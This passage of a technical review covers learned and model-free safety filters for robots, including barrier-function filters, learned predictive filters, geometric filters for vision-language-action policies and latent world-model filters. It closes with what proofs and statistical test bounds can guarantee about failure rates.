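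A larger gap is that no theorem covers the value and the derivatives changing at once, as they do in training. One theorem proves that the value converges while a term that depends on the derivatives stays fixed, and the other proves that the derivatives converge while the value stays fixed. Kim and Kim only slow the changes in training, using delayed copies of the networks, a common technique in reinforcement learning.

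The simulations support the method better than the theorems do. On a double integrator, the learned functions matched the analytic solution, including its jumps, for time intervals from 0.005 to 0.1 seconds. Kim and Kim also used trained filters while a policy learned to control a two-link pendulum on a cart, with rewards that drew the cart towards its limits or made it move fast. They did the same with Hopper, a one-legged robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground and so violates the assumption of smooth dynamics. In each task, the policy failed much less often and reached higher returns sooner with their filter than with the hyperplane filter of Lavanakul and colleagues or a switching version of their own filter.

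Kim and Kim also counted how often the quadratic program had no solution. In a million calls, it always had one on the double integrator and on two inverted-pendulum systems, but on Hopper it had none in 0.23 percent of calls. When there is no solution, the filter takes the action with the highest learned V̇. The count only checks whether the two networks are consistent with each other, because the program has a solution whenever m(x) ≥ −αV(x), and two networks that are wrong in compatible ways would also satisfy this condition.

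### State-action barrier functions

The filter of He and colleagues does not assume that the action enters the dynamics linearly. It uses a state-action control barrier function, a function Q(x, u) with a safe set S that meets three conditions (with the signs used here):

- S is not empty and contains no failure state.
- In every state of S, at least one available action has Q(x, u) ≥ 0.
- Any such action leads to another state in S.

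The filter executes the nearest action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0. The third condition ensures that the robot stays in S, and the second ensures that it always has a permitted action there.

He and colleagues give three main ways to learn Q from recorded transitions. They differ in what the designer must already have.

When the designer already has a barrier function h, each recorded transition from state x to x′ gets the label min{g(x), h(x′)/β}, where β is the share of h that must remain after each step. A network then learns to predict these labels. This requires no dynamics model, because the next state x′ comes from the recorded data.

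The designer runs a safe expert controller from many starting states. States on paths that reached the target without a violation count as safe, and the network learns a Q that accepts the expert's actions there. The resulting safe set cannot be larger than the region from which the expert can reach the target safely.

Reinforcement learning solves the undiscounted safety Bellman equation from transitions alone. This equation has many solutions, as in the parked robot example. He and colleagues prove that every solution with a non-empty safe set is a valid barrier function, so a wrong solution makes the filter too cautious rather than unsafe. An extra training term pushes the network towards the solution with the largest safe set.

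For the first scheme, He and colleagues prove how learning error affects safety. Suppose the learned Q is never off by more than ε. The filter may then find no action with a learned score of at least zero, so it has to accept slightly negative scores, down to

−ε(1 + β)/(1 − β)

In return, h can fall as low as −2βε/(1 − β). With ε = 1 cm and β = 0.5, the filter accepts learned scores down to −3 cm, so the true score of an accepted action is at least −4 cm. The true score is at most the next step's h divided by β, so h is at least −2 cm at the next step. From such a state, some action has a true score of at least −2 cm and hence a learned score of at least −3 cm, so the filter always has an action it can accept. If the designer has moved the safety limit inwards by 2 cm, the robot never crosses the real limit.

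A filter that brakes earlier and more gently needs a larger buffer. At β = 0.8, the same 1 cm error requires an 8 cm buffer. The barrier condition also has to hold just outside the original set, where h must rise again. The braking robot's stopping-distance function does not meet this requirement, because full braking only keeps h constant. To meet it, a designer would have to define h as if the robot's brakes were weaker than they are.

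The expert scheme has a similar bound, with a buffer of 2ε/(1 − β), but the scheme that learns from transitions alone has none. This scheme's Bellman equation is not a contraction, according to He and colleagues, so the learning error may be unbounded. This scheme also corresponds to β = 1, where the formulas divide by zero. The proof therefore covers only the schemes that start from existing safety knowledge.

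They tested that last scheme most thoroughly, on a simulated car with four state variables among four obstacles. For comparison, they learned a dynamics model and built an ordinary CBF filter on it. The table gives safety rates from 141 starting states.

| Nominal controller | No filter | CBF with learned dynamics | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers straight for the target | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
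| Steers for the target, repelled by obstacles | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

He and colleagues suggest that the CBF filter did worse because errors in the model and in the barrier function add up. All the starting states lay inside both filters' learned safe sets, where a valid barrier function would have prevented every violation. But the car failed from 5 of the 141 states in the third row, so the learned function was not quite valid.

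The filter raised the cost of reaching the target in three of the four cases, for example from 114 to 154 in the first row. In the second row it lowered the cost from 373 to 156, probably by steering the car out of the dead ends where the repelling controller tends to get stuck.

Because Q can be any neural network, the filter has to solve a nonlinear problem, and a solver may return a poor answer. In *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) make Q quadratic in the action and curved so that the permitted actions form a convex set, which makes the nearest permitted action easy to find. However, a quadratic fits the true function less well, so the designer has to allow for more error.

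This version learns from a known model, and its error bound is simpler. If Q is off by at most Δ, the robot exceeds its limits by at most Δ for as long as the filter keeps finding permitted actions. To guarantee that a permitted action always exists, the designer can train on a barrier function for which the best action always scores at least λ. The filter then permits only actions with a learned score of at least λ − Δ. The best action always meets this threshold, and every permitted action has a true score of at least λ − 2Δ, so it is safe if Δ ≤ λ/2.

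In simulations of a pendulum between elastic walls, the quadratic form of this stricter filter kept the pendulum within its limits more often than an unrestricted network did. He et al. attribute the difference mainly to poor solutions from the nonlinear solver. *FAITH* (2026), which addresses robots with many joints, avoids the solver by training a second network to output the correction. This network returns an action even if none satisfies the constraint, but its learning errors can cause violations when a valid action exists.

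### A predictive filter with learned coefficients

A predictive safety filter for a linear system, x_next = Ax + Bu, solves a quadratic program over a sequence of future actions y. The matrices A and B enter the program only through the coefficients of its constraints. Yin and colleagues keep the program and learn the coefficients:

minimise ‖y₁ − u_nominal‖² plus a small penalty on the rest of y

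subject to Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0

The filter executes y₁, the first action. H, W and b are constant, so the cart-pole filter, with four state variables, four entries in y and 30 constraints, has only 270 numbers to learn. The later entries of y need not remain a plan for future actions, because training can use them in whatever way helps the first action.

Yin and colleagues run exactly ten iterations of a standard solver. Each iteration applies a linear map and sets negative entries to zero, as a layer of a neural network does, so the training algorithm can adjust the coefficients through the whole calculation. Lu, Li and colleagues introduced this design for complete controllers in *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control* (2023) and used it to make a real vehicle drift. The filter's reward penalises violations and changes to the nominal action, and includes a bonus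 for every step survived so that the filter does not learn to end episodes early.

The main test was a simulated cart-pole. The cart had to stay within 2 units of the centre and the pole within 0.5 radians of vertical. The nominal controller received random noise with mean n, so a larger n pushed the cart harder in one direction. The comparison included a model-based predictive filter and an ordinary neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of time steps with a violation, over 100 episodes per setting.

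| Task and noise | No filter | Model-based filter | Plain network | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, n = 5 | 78.67 | 0.00 | 7.37 | 0.00 |
| Balancing, n = 8 | 85.31 | infeasible | 9.56 | 0.00 |
| Tracking, n = 5 | 23.31 | 68.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tracking, n = 8 | 97.33 | infeasible | 0.67 | 0.00 |

No filter was needed at n = 0 or n = 1. In those cases, the model-based filter changed the nominal actions far less than the learned program did, though both changed them very little. The learned program needed about 1/36 as much arithmetic per step as the model-based filter. It had no failures in 100 episodes, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

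The comparison with the plain network is more informative, because both filters were trained by reinforcement learning. It suggests that the structure of the optimisation problem helps. The model-based filter was at a disadvantage because it planned with linearised equations, while the simulated cart-pole followed the nonlinear ones. In tracking at n = 5, it led to nearly three times as many violations as the unfiltered controller, although a sound predictive filter should never increase them.

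Yin and colleagues attribute the model-based filter's infeasibility to its short planning horizon, which they say lets the system drift into states it cannot recover from. But a predictive filter with an exact model and a valid terminal set can always reuse the rest of its last plan, however short the horizon. The linearisation cannot be the whole explanation either, because the filter also became infeasible on a double integrator, which is linear. The cause may have been its terminal set, its starting states or its solver's numerical tolerance. The experiment therefore shows only that the learned program beat this baseline, not how it would compare with a carefully built predictive filter.

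### What the certificate requires

Yin and colleagues chose the quadratic program partly because its solutions satisfy known optimality conditions, which makes a formal check possible after training. The check uses these conditions to express the filter's output u, then searches jointly over all states x in a chosen safe set and all nominal actions for a case where the next state, Ax + Bu, falls outside the set. If even the worst case stays inside, the set is invariant under the filter. This search is hard to solve exactly, so they propose a relaxation that gives a conservative bound on the worst case. If the bound also stays inside the set, it proves safety, but otherwise the check is inconclusive.

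The check therefore needs A and B, the model that training did not use. Checking the coefficients H, W and b alone cannot be enough, because the same values may keep one robot safe but let another with weaker brakes hit the wall.

The theorem covers only linear systems, so it doesn't apply to the nonlinear cart-pole in the main experiment. It also assumes that the solver has converged, but the filter was trained with ten solver iterations. Running the solver for longer would satisfy the assumption, but it would take more computation, and the certified filter could then behave differently from the trained one.

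The theorem also misses states in which the learned program has no solution. Such a state satisfies none of the optimality conditions, so the search excludes it and the check can still succeed. A separate test would close this gap without needing a model. The states for which the program has a solution form a convex set, so if the safe set is bounded and has flat sides, testing its corners is enough.

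Yin and colleagues report no computed certificate for any of their three systems, even the double integrator, which has known A and B and only two state variables. An engineer without a model could estimate A and B from data, but the theorem does not cover errors in those estimates, and Yin and colleagues leave extending it to uncertain systems for future work.

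## Filters that replace the full model with a simulator, a simplified model or a learned one

Yin and colleagues needed a dynamics model only to certify their filter. Many other filters use a model at runtime, even though their developers call them model-free or build them for robots without full equations of motion. These filters can prevent only the hazards that their models represent.

### A simulator queried at every step

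Zhao, He and Liu (2021), in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the implicit safe set algorithm for mobile robots that must avoid obstacles on a flat floor. The algorithm gives each state a safety index φ, which is zero or negative when the robot is safe. As with the robot at the wall, distance alone is not enough. In an unsafe state that Zhao and colleagues picked at random, no action at all lowered an index based on distance. They therefore include the rate ḋ at which the distance d to the obstacle changes:

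φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

Here d_min is the smallest permitted distance, and σ, n and k are positive constants. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step and accepts it if φ is then at most zero. If φ was already positive, the filter accepts any action that does not raise it.

A design rule sets the constants using only the robot's limits. For n = 1, it requires k ≥ v_max/a, where v_max is the top speed and a is the greatest deceleration. If the braking robot from the earlier sections has a top speed of 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², k must be at least 0.5 seconds. With d_min and σ close to zero, the robot must stay 0.5 m from the wall at 1 m/s, which is twice its stopping distance.

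If the simulator rejects the nominal action, the filter searches outwards from that action in several directions. It lengthens its steps until the simulator accepts an action, then uses bisection to find the edge of the safe region. It executes the nearest safe action it finds. If no direction leads to a safe action, it starts again from points spread over the whole action space.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe set, assuming that time steps are vanishingly short, the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits, and at most one obstacle is critical at a time. In Safety Gym, a collection of simulated navigation tasks, the filter prevented every violation during training, even on a robot with 12 action dimensions. The policies earned about 95 percent as much reward as existing safe-learning methods, which allowed some violations.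 But the filter's predictions were exact because it used the same simulator in which the robot was moving. The filter was also slow, and simulation took up 98 percent of the computing time. Searching in three directions instead of ten cut the time by 70 percent and the reward by 26 percent.

In principle, a filter like this can guard against anything the simulator reproduces, including contact, as Bolla's lookahead did with an exact simulator. The 2021 version covers only collisions in a plane, because its index includes just distance and speed.

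### A safe velocity and a controller that follows it

Molnar and colleagues use a much simpler model, in which the robot moves at exactly the velocity the filter commands. Let q be the robot's configuration, meaning its position and joint angles. The filter looks for the velocity v_s closest to the desired one that satisfies

∇h(q) · v_s ≥ −αh(q)

This is the CBF condition with a velocity in place of the motor command. For the robot at the wall, h is the distance d, so the robot's approach speed may be at most αd. With α = 2 per second, that allows 1 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.1 m. The formula does not include the robot's mass or braking strength.

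Suppose the robot starts out faster than v_s by e₀, and the tracking controller reduces this error to e₀exp(−λt) after t seconds. Molnar and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if λ > α and it starts far enough from the boundary. At the wall, the second condition is

d₀ ≥ e₀/(λ − α)

With α = 2 and λ = 5, a robot that is 0.5 m/s too fast must start at least 0.17 m from the wall. If λ were smaller than α, the permitted approach would close the distance faster than the controller removed the speed error, and the robot would eventually hit the wall from any starting point.

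The condition on λ is easy to misapply. The simplest tracking controller applies a force proportional to the error, with gain K. It does not anticipate that v_s falls as the robot gets closer, which acts like a disturbance, and Molnar and colleagues then prove only that the robot stays within an enlarged set. For a robot of unit mass approaching the wall, this controller gives

d̈ = −Kḋ − Kαd

which is the equation of a damped spring. It overshoots, in this case into the wall, if α > K/4. Molnar and colleagues simulated this controller with K = 1 per second and round obstacles. The robot was safe with α at 0.1 and 0.2 but not at 0.5 and 1. By their formula λ was 1, so the run with α = 0.5 satisfied λ > α and still violated the safety limit.

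They advise starting with α near zero and raising it gradually. In *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025) instead estimate the tracking rate from data, and they tested the result on a UR5e arm. With α = 0.2 per second, the same safe-velocity formula steered both a racing drone and a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom around obstacles at known positions, and only the tracking controllers differed. But because h depends only on the configuration, the filter cannot encode a limit on speed or force.

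### Geometric filters on vision-language-action policies

This approach suits VLA policies, which often command gripper movements and leave the joints to an existing controller. The filter then has to find the obstacles in camera images.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a filter, AEGIS, in *VLSA*. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and outputs the name of the object most likely to be in the way. Another network locates that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS encloses these points in the smallest possible ellipsoid and the gripper in a second one, and uses the distance between the ellipsoids as its barrier function. In simulation, it models motion only by taking the gripper to move and turn at 0.2 times the commanded values. Its quadratic program has one constraint and takes about 0.4 milliseconds to solve.

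Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has picked the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both bodies. AEGIS can violate the second condition when it removes stray points, because it discards the 20 percent farthest from the centre, and some of these may belong to the obstacle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, which they created by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target object or in the robot's path. Across 1,600 episodes, AEGIS raised the safety rate of the π0.5 policy from 17.1 to 68.9 percent and its success rate from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. Success improved partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles, which then blocked its view of the target. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. The filter constrains only the gripper, so the rest of the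 arm can also hit things.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and any object it holds. They use depth data to divide the workspace into free and occupied cells, then solve Poisson's equation in the free space:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle surface

Between two parallel walls a distance L apart, with f = −c, the solution is h = cx(L − x)/2. It is zero at both walls and highest halfway between them. Around obstacles of any shape, the solution is also smooth and positive throughout the free space, so designers can use it as a barrier function without fitting ellipsoids.

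The filter evaluates h at several hundred points on the robot's surface, and each point adds a linear constraint on the joint velocities. Enlarging the obstacles by the spacing between the points protects the surface between them. When the gripper picks something up, the filter adds points around the held object. Speed is the main difficulty, because a 1 cm grid over a 2.4 m wide workspace takes 262 milliseconds per cycle. Combining a 3 cm grid for the whole workspace with a 1 cm grid around the task reduces this to 8.5 milliseconds.

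The safety proof holds only if the map contains every obstacle, the held object does not slip, and the arm follows the commanded velocities. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the filters on SafeLIBERO with π0.5 as the nominal policy. They changed the collision detection and the success criteria and gave AEGIS the correct obstacle names, so their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Filter | Success rate | Safety rate | Safe-success rate |
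|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many episodes with collisions as AEGIS, but the two filters completed about the same share of tasks safely. VLPSA avoided every collision but didn't finish the task in 39 percent of its episodes, compared with 19 percent for AEGIS. AEGIS completed more tasks safely in the suite that varies the target object (55.0 percent against 38.2), while VLPSA completed more in the suite of long tasks (50.2 percent against 26.0). Much of VLPSA's benefit comes from protecting the held object, as the third row shows.

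Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a real Franka arm that moved a banana into a bowl. The arm avoided the clutter on the table, and in another run it completed the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering the workspace. These were individual demonstrations, so they give no failure rate.

Both filters represent only where surfaces are. They could not stop the gripper from crushing the banana and would allow the arm to tip a full cup in empty space. VLPSA also removes the target object from its map so the gripper can reach it, which leaves the target unprotected.

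### Learned world models

A world model can learn from recordings to predict spills. Its encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a second network predicts how an action will change that state.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute a safety filter inside such a model. They label recorded images as safe or failed, train a classifier on the latent states, and use its output as the safety margin. They then train a critic to solve the discounted safety Bellman equation on sequences that the world model generates, so this stage requires no further failures on the robot. At runtime, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the nominal action, and the fallback policy takes over if that state has a low value.

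In a simple test with a simulated car that had to avoid a circle, the fallback policy performed almost as well using images as using the true state. From 250 states in which a crash was avoidable, it avoided the crash in 240 cases using images and in 246 using the true state. The quality of the recordings mattered more. When they contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have prevented the crash. Recordings that lack failures are more dangerous, since the filter cannot protect against an outcome that the world model has not learned to predict.

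The latent state let the filter work on a harder simulated task, in which an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a filter based on distance would have been useless. In one recorded failure, the critic predicted at step 14 that the red blocks were bound to fall, and they had fallen completely by step 28. Over 50 episodes, the filter raised the safe-success rate from 64 to 80 percent, and the robot finished every episode that had no violation. SQRL, an earlier method that predicts the probability of failure, reached 68 percent at one threshold but only 8 percent at a slightly stricter one, because the robot left most episodes unfinished.

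On a real Franka arm, the filter had to keep Skittles from spilling out of an open bag. The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations that ended in a spill. With a nominal policy that lifted the bag by the wrong end, the filter reduced spills from 11 to 4 in 15 attempts, and three of those four involved a single Skittle. A good policy dropped one Skittle in 15 attempts both with and without the filter. These counts include only attempts in which the robot had grasped the bag, so they do not measure success at the whole task.

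The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects while the prediction network had learned only how Skittles bags move.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses such cases by treating unfamiliar transitions as failures. The filter intervenes if the predicted safety value is low or if the world model's uncertainty about the proposed action exceeds a threshold. Training assigns a negative safety margin to highly uncertain transitions, so the critic also learns to rate actions that lead towards them as unsafe. The filter therefore rejects harmless actions that are missing from the recordings. It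 may also miss a change that the encoder does not capture, such as a stiffer bag with nearly the same latent state as a soft one.

A latent filter normally has to be retrained for each new definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define failure at runtime by supplying an image of it. A small network, trained on labelled examples, maps latent states to a space in which similar failures lie close together. The filter treats a state as a failure if it is similar enough to the user's image. Training uses random images from the recordings as possible failures, so one critic covers many of them.

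A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold. The user supplies pairs of images that should count as the same failure, and the method finds a threshold that recognises at least a chosen share, such as 90 percent, of new pairs of the same kind. This guarantee covers recognising a failure in an image but not the critic's prediction that a failure is coming, although the filter applies the same threshold to that prediction.

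With the simulated car and many possible obstacle positions, AnySafe's fallback policy stayed safe from 92.4 percent of the starting states, compared with 98.8 percent for a version given the true positions. On a Franka arm that swept chocolates across a table, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards regions the user had forbidden. The chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2 percent of the time. AnySafe also detected a forbidden region that lay between the regions of three specialised filters, which all missed it. It is designed to work only with images like those in the world model's training data.

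### Camera filters trained with a simulator's true state

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so developers can use it to train a filter that later works from images alone. The filter needs no predictive model at runtime.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a critic that takes a written constraint, such as "avoid the milk box", as an input. The filter resembles the latent filters above but has no world model. The critic learns from simulated episodes, and its input comes from the part of π0.5 that processes images and language. If the critic scores the nominal action too low, the filter samples both actions from a fallback policy and small variations of the nominal action, then executes the acceptable one closest to the nominal action.

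Tabbara and colleagues compared this version with one that received the true positions and an explicit code for the constraint. They also trained separate filters for each object. In one task the robot carried a block to a goal. In the other it wiped dirt off a table, and success was measured as the share of dirt removed. Each figure comes from 50 scenes. The intervention rate is the average share of time steps in which the filter changed the action.

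| Filter | Carrying: success | Collisions | Interventions | Wiping: success | Collisions | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | – | 62.0% | 84% | – |
| True state, one filter per object | 62% | 48% | 17.7% | 14.9% | 18% | 20.4% |
| True state, one general filter | 60% | 46% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 48% | 19.4% |
| Images, one filter per object | 54% | 56% | 18.6% | 6.4% | 58% | 17.9% |
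| Images, one general filter | 40% | 46% | 18.4% | 6.4% | 72% | 12.5% |

Switching the general filter from the true state to images lowered success at carrying from 60 to 40 percent and left the collision rate unchanged. In wiping, the switch raised the collision rate from 48 to 72 percent. But perception is only part of the problem, because the general filter still allowed collisions in nearly half of the episodes when it had the true state. All the filters also reduced success sharply. Success fell most in wiping, where the robot left 85 percent of the dirt on the table even with the best filter.

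The results were better when the constraint specified the robot's next action. In a stacking task with three blocks, the constraint sentence specified which block to grasp, while the nominal controller always reached for the nearest one, which was the wrong block at the start. Without a filter, the robot never built the stack. With the general filter, it built the stack in 48 percent of episodes using the true state and 52 percent using images, and the filter intervened in 19 and 32 percent of time steps, respectively. With four blocks, success fell to 14 percent using the true state and to zero using images.

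The filter does respond to the words of the constraint. When the controller drove the robot towards one of two objects, the robot touched the object that the constraint did not mention in 74 percent of carrying scenes and the forbidden object in 26 percent. With objects that the filter had not seen in training, the rates were 60 and 52 percent, so the filter barely distinguished between the two objects.

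Language could in principle describe hazards such as spills or fragile objects, but training a filter to avoid them requires a way to label those failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as judges, and the most accurate overall detected only 56 percent of the failures. They therefore trained even the image-based filters on distances supplied by the simulator, so these filters have learned only hazards that a geometric filter can also represent.

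In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtained better results on a narrower problem, in which a wheeled robot must avoid walls, furniture and a walking person. They reconstructed three real places as photorealistic simulations. In each one, a CBF filter with access to true positions acted as a teacher. Through training called distillation, a student network learned to reproduce the teacher's corrected actions from three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the nominal action.

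Yoo and colleagues let the teacher respond only to obstacles that appeared in the student's images, because the student cannot learn to react to something it cannot see. The teacher had to estimate the person's velocity from the moments when the person was visible in those images. This estimate goes out of date when the person speeds up or turns, so the teacher kept an extra margin. Without the margin, the student's robot hit the person in 15.3 percent of trials, compared with 10.8 percent with it. The teacher also labelled many altered actions for each recorded scene, which showed the student the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

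The safety rate, averaged over three nominal policies and the three simulated places, was 53.0 percent without a filter, 86.1 percent with the student and 91.5 percent with the teacher. The safe-success rates were 48.9, 74.0 and 76.8 percent. An earlier filter that computes its barrier from a 3D map averaged 73 percent for safety and 63 percent for safe success, even though it received the person's true position. Its barrier treats the world as static, so it ignores the person's velocity.

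On the real robot, Yoo and colleagues ran 90 episodes with the student and 90 without a filter, with five people who did not appear in the training data. The student raised the number of collision-free episodes from 39 to 71 and safe successes from 37 to 62. Timeouts also rose, from 2 to 9, because the filter slowed the robot in crowded areas. The student takes about 9 milliseconds per action on the robot's own computer and needs no map or depth sensor. But each place needed its own reconstruction and student, and they have not yet shown that a student works in a place it was not trained for.

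## What can be guaranteed without a model

Most of the evidence for learned filters is failure counts from tests. Some developers also offer proofs, but every proof depends on something the developer knows or assumes about the robot. The table ranks the claims a developer can make about a filtered robot from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The robot stays in the safe set for ever | An exact dynamics model, an exact state estimate and a valid controlled-invariant set |
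| It stays there under every disturbance up to a stated bound | A dynamics model and a correct bound on its error |
| It fails in at most a share ε of cases, with a stated confidence | Independent test cases from the conditions of use |
| Training would reach the correct critic if it continued for ever | Conditions on the learning algorithm, such as exact updates |
| The robot did not fail in the tests | The tests |

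The theorems behind control barrier functions (CBFs), reachability and predictive filters prove that a system that starts in a safe set stays there for all time. No real machine meets their conditions exactly, so engineers who want a proof for one usually include a disturbance bound. A convergence theorem describes a learning algorithm and does not bound the errors of the network that a developer deploys after a week of training. Many tests without a failure are better evidence about that network, even though "it did not fail in the tests" is formally the weakest claim.

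Learned filters can also come with invariance proofs. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that every permitted action, in every state of the safe set, leads to a state in the set. This assumption covers how the robot moves from infinitely many states, and Yin and colleagues need a dynamics model to check a similar condition for their certificate.

### Why recorded data cannot prove invariance

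Suppose a developer records a finite number of transitions of a deterministic robot. An algorithm uses them to produce a filter and a certificate that this filter keeps the robot inside a set S. S contains infinitely many states, so it contains some state z that the robot never visited.

A second robot could move exactly like the first, except that every action from z leads to a failure. Both robots produce the same recordings, so the algorithm returns the same filter and the same certificate for both, but the certificate is false for the second robot. This is true for any algorithm and any finite number of recordings. A randomized algorithm would issue the false certificate as often as the true one.

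The only exceptions to this argument are sets that consist entirely of recorded states. For example, if a recording shows that a parked robot stays parked when it brakes, that single state is a proven but useless invariant set.

The second robot is physically odd because it behaves normally in every state around z. A more realistic example is a floor with a small patch of oil that the robot never crossed during training. To certify anything useful, the developer needs an assumption that rules out such cases. Equations of motion are one such assumption, and smoothness is a weaker one.

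### What smoothness buys and costs

A function q is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

Let S be the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, and let q(x) be the value of h one step after x when the robot follows its fallback policy. Suppose q has a known Lipschitz constant L. The developer starts the robot in a state x₁ and measures q(x₁). If q(x₁) ≥ Lr, then q is non-negative at every state within distance r of x₁, so the fallback policy takes the robot from any of those states into S in one step. Once a finite number of these neighbourhoods cover S, the developer has proved that S is invariant under the fallback policy.

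The maximal safe set of the braking robot cannot pass this test, because full braking only keeps h constant, so q is zero on the boundary and leaves no margin for neighbouring states. The developer has to choose a smaller set, such as the one that assumes braking of 1.6 m/s², where h = d − v²/3.2. At 1 m/s, one 0.1-second step of full braking at 2 m/s² then raises h by 2.25 cm. Being 1 cm closer to the wall lowers q by 1 cm, and moving 1 cm/s faster lowers it by about 0.6 cm. One test on the boundary at this speed therefore covers the states within about 1.4 cm and 1.4 cm/s.

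As with the grids for reachability, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives twelve as the number of variables for an accurate model of a flying drone. With ten grid points per axis, twelve variables need 10¹² tests, which would take about 32,000 years at one test per second. Halving the grid spacing would multiply that time by 4,096. Legged robots need 30 to 50 variables.

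The developer also has to know L. Recordings can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound, because q may change faster somewhere between the recorded states. This is a serious problem for tasks that involve contact. Whether a finger touches a glass or misses it by a millimetre can lead to a very different outcome, so L may be very large or may not exist.

Limiting how fast a network's output can change makes the learned score smooth but not the robot's behaviour, so it does not solve this problem. Ahmed and Begum limit their critic in this way and also argue that small gripper movements change visibility, recognisability and graspability only slightly. They infer from this that an action between two safe ones is "likely" safe. They call this assurance empirical and restrict it to scenes like those in their digital twin.

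### Does a model-based proof do better?

A defender of model-free filters can reply that a model-based proof also holds only for the model. Engineers check their equations with a finite number of measurements, so the argument about the unvisited state z applies there too. If the real brakes are weaker than those in the model, the robot can hit the wall even though the proof is correct.

This reply is right, but it doesn't make the two kinds of filter equally trustworthy. The proof for the braking robot depends on a single number, which an engineer can measure on worn brakes and wet floors and then lower for caution. The physics used with that number has proved reliable on many other machines. A learned critic has tens of thousands of weights or more, none of which corresponds to anything measurable, so a developer can only check its outputs. If the critic was trained in a simulator, its safety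 depends on both the simulator's equations and how well the network learned from them.

A model's advantage shrinks as the model becomes less certain. For a robot hand holding a wet glass, any bound on the friction may be a guess, and a proof based on that guess could be weaker evidence of safety than a few thousand trials with real glasses.

### Bounds on the probability of failure

If a robot fails in a share p of all episodes, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5 percent whenever p is larger than

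1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n episodes without a failure, a developer can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. More exactly, the bound is 13.9 percent after 20 such episodes, 5.8 percent after 50, and 1.5 percent after 200. TAIL-Safe's perfect scores came from 50 real and 200 simulated episodes per condition, so they are compatible with failure rates of up to 5.8 percent in the real episodes and 1.5 percent in simulation. A bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

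When k of the N test episodes fail, the bound is the value of ε at which the two sides of this formula are equal:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

The left side is the chance of seeing at most k failures in N episodes if the true failure rate is ε, and 1 − β is the confidence. With k = 0 and β = 0.05, the equation reduces to the earlier formula for episodes without failures. Small samples with failures give very weak bounds. For example, the four-legged robot of Wu and colleagues played the attacker against a human and avoided violations in 8 of 10 rounds, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 51 percent.

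Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, apply the same formula to learned reachability values. In their main example, three simulated cars drive at constant speed and must avoid one another. The system has nine state variables, too many for a grid, so a network learns V. The candidate safe set S contains the states whose learned value is above a threshold. The check has four steps:

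1. Draw N states independently from S.
2. Simulate the learned fallback policy from each state for a fixed time.
3. Count the runs that fail, k.
4. Solve the formula for ε.

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of S is unsafe. The network's errors do not affect this conclusion, because the outcome from each state comes from a simulated run.

Two statistical methods lead to this result. Scenario optimisation treats each sampled state as a constraint in an optimisation problem and the k failures as constraints that the designer gives up. Conformal prediction ranks the runs by their smallest safety margin. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the N old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it is safe with probability at least

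(N − k)/(N + 1)

For 50 clean episodes, this method guarantees 98.0 percent on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. The formula for clean episodes guarantees only 94.2 percent because it also allows for the chance that the developer drew an unusually favorable sample. Lin and Bansal prove that the two methods give identical bounds when both have to meet the same confidence level.

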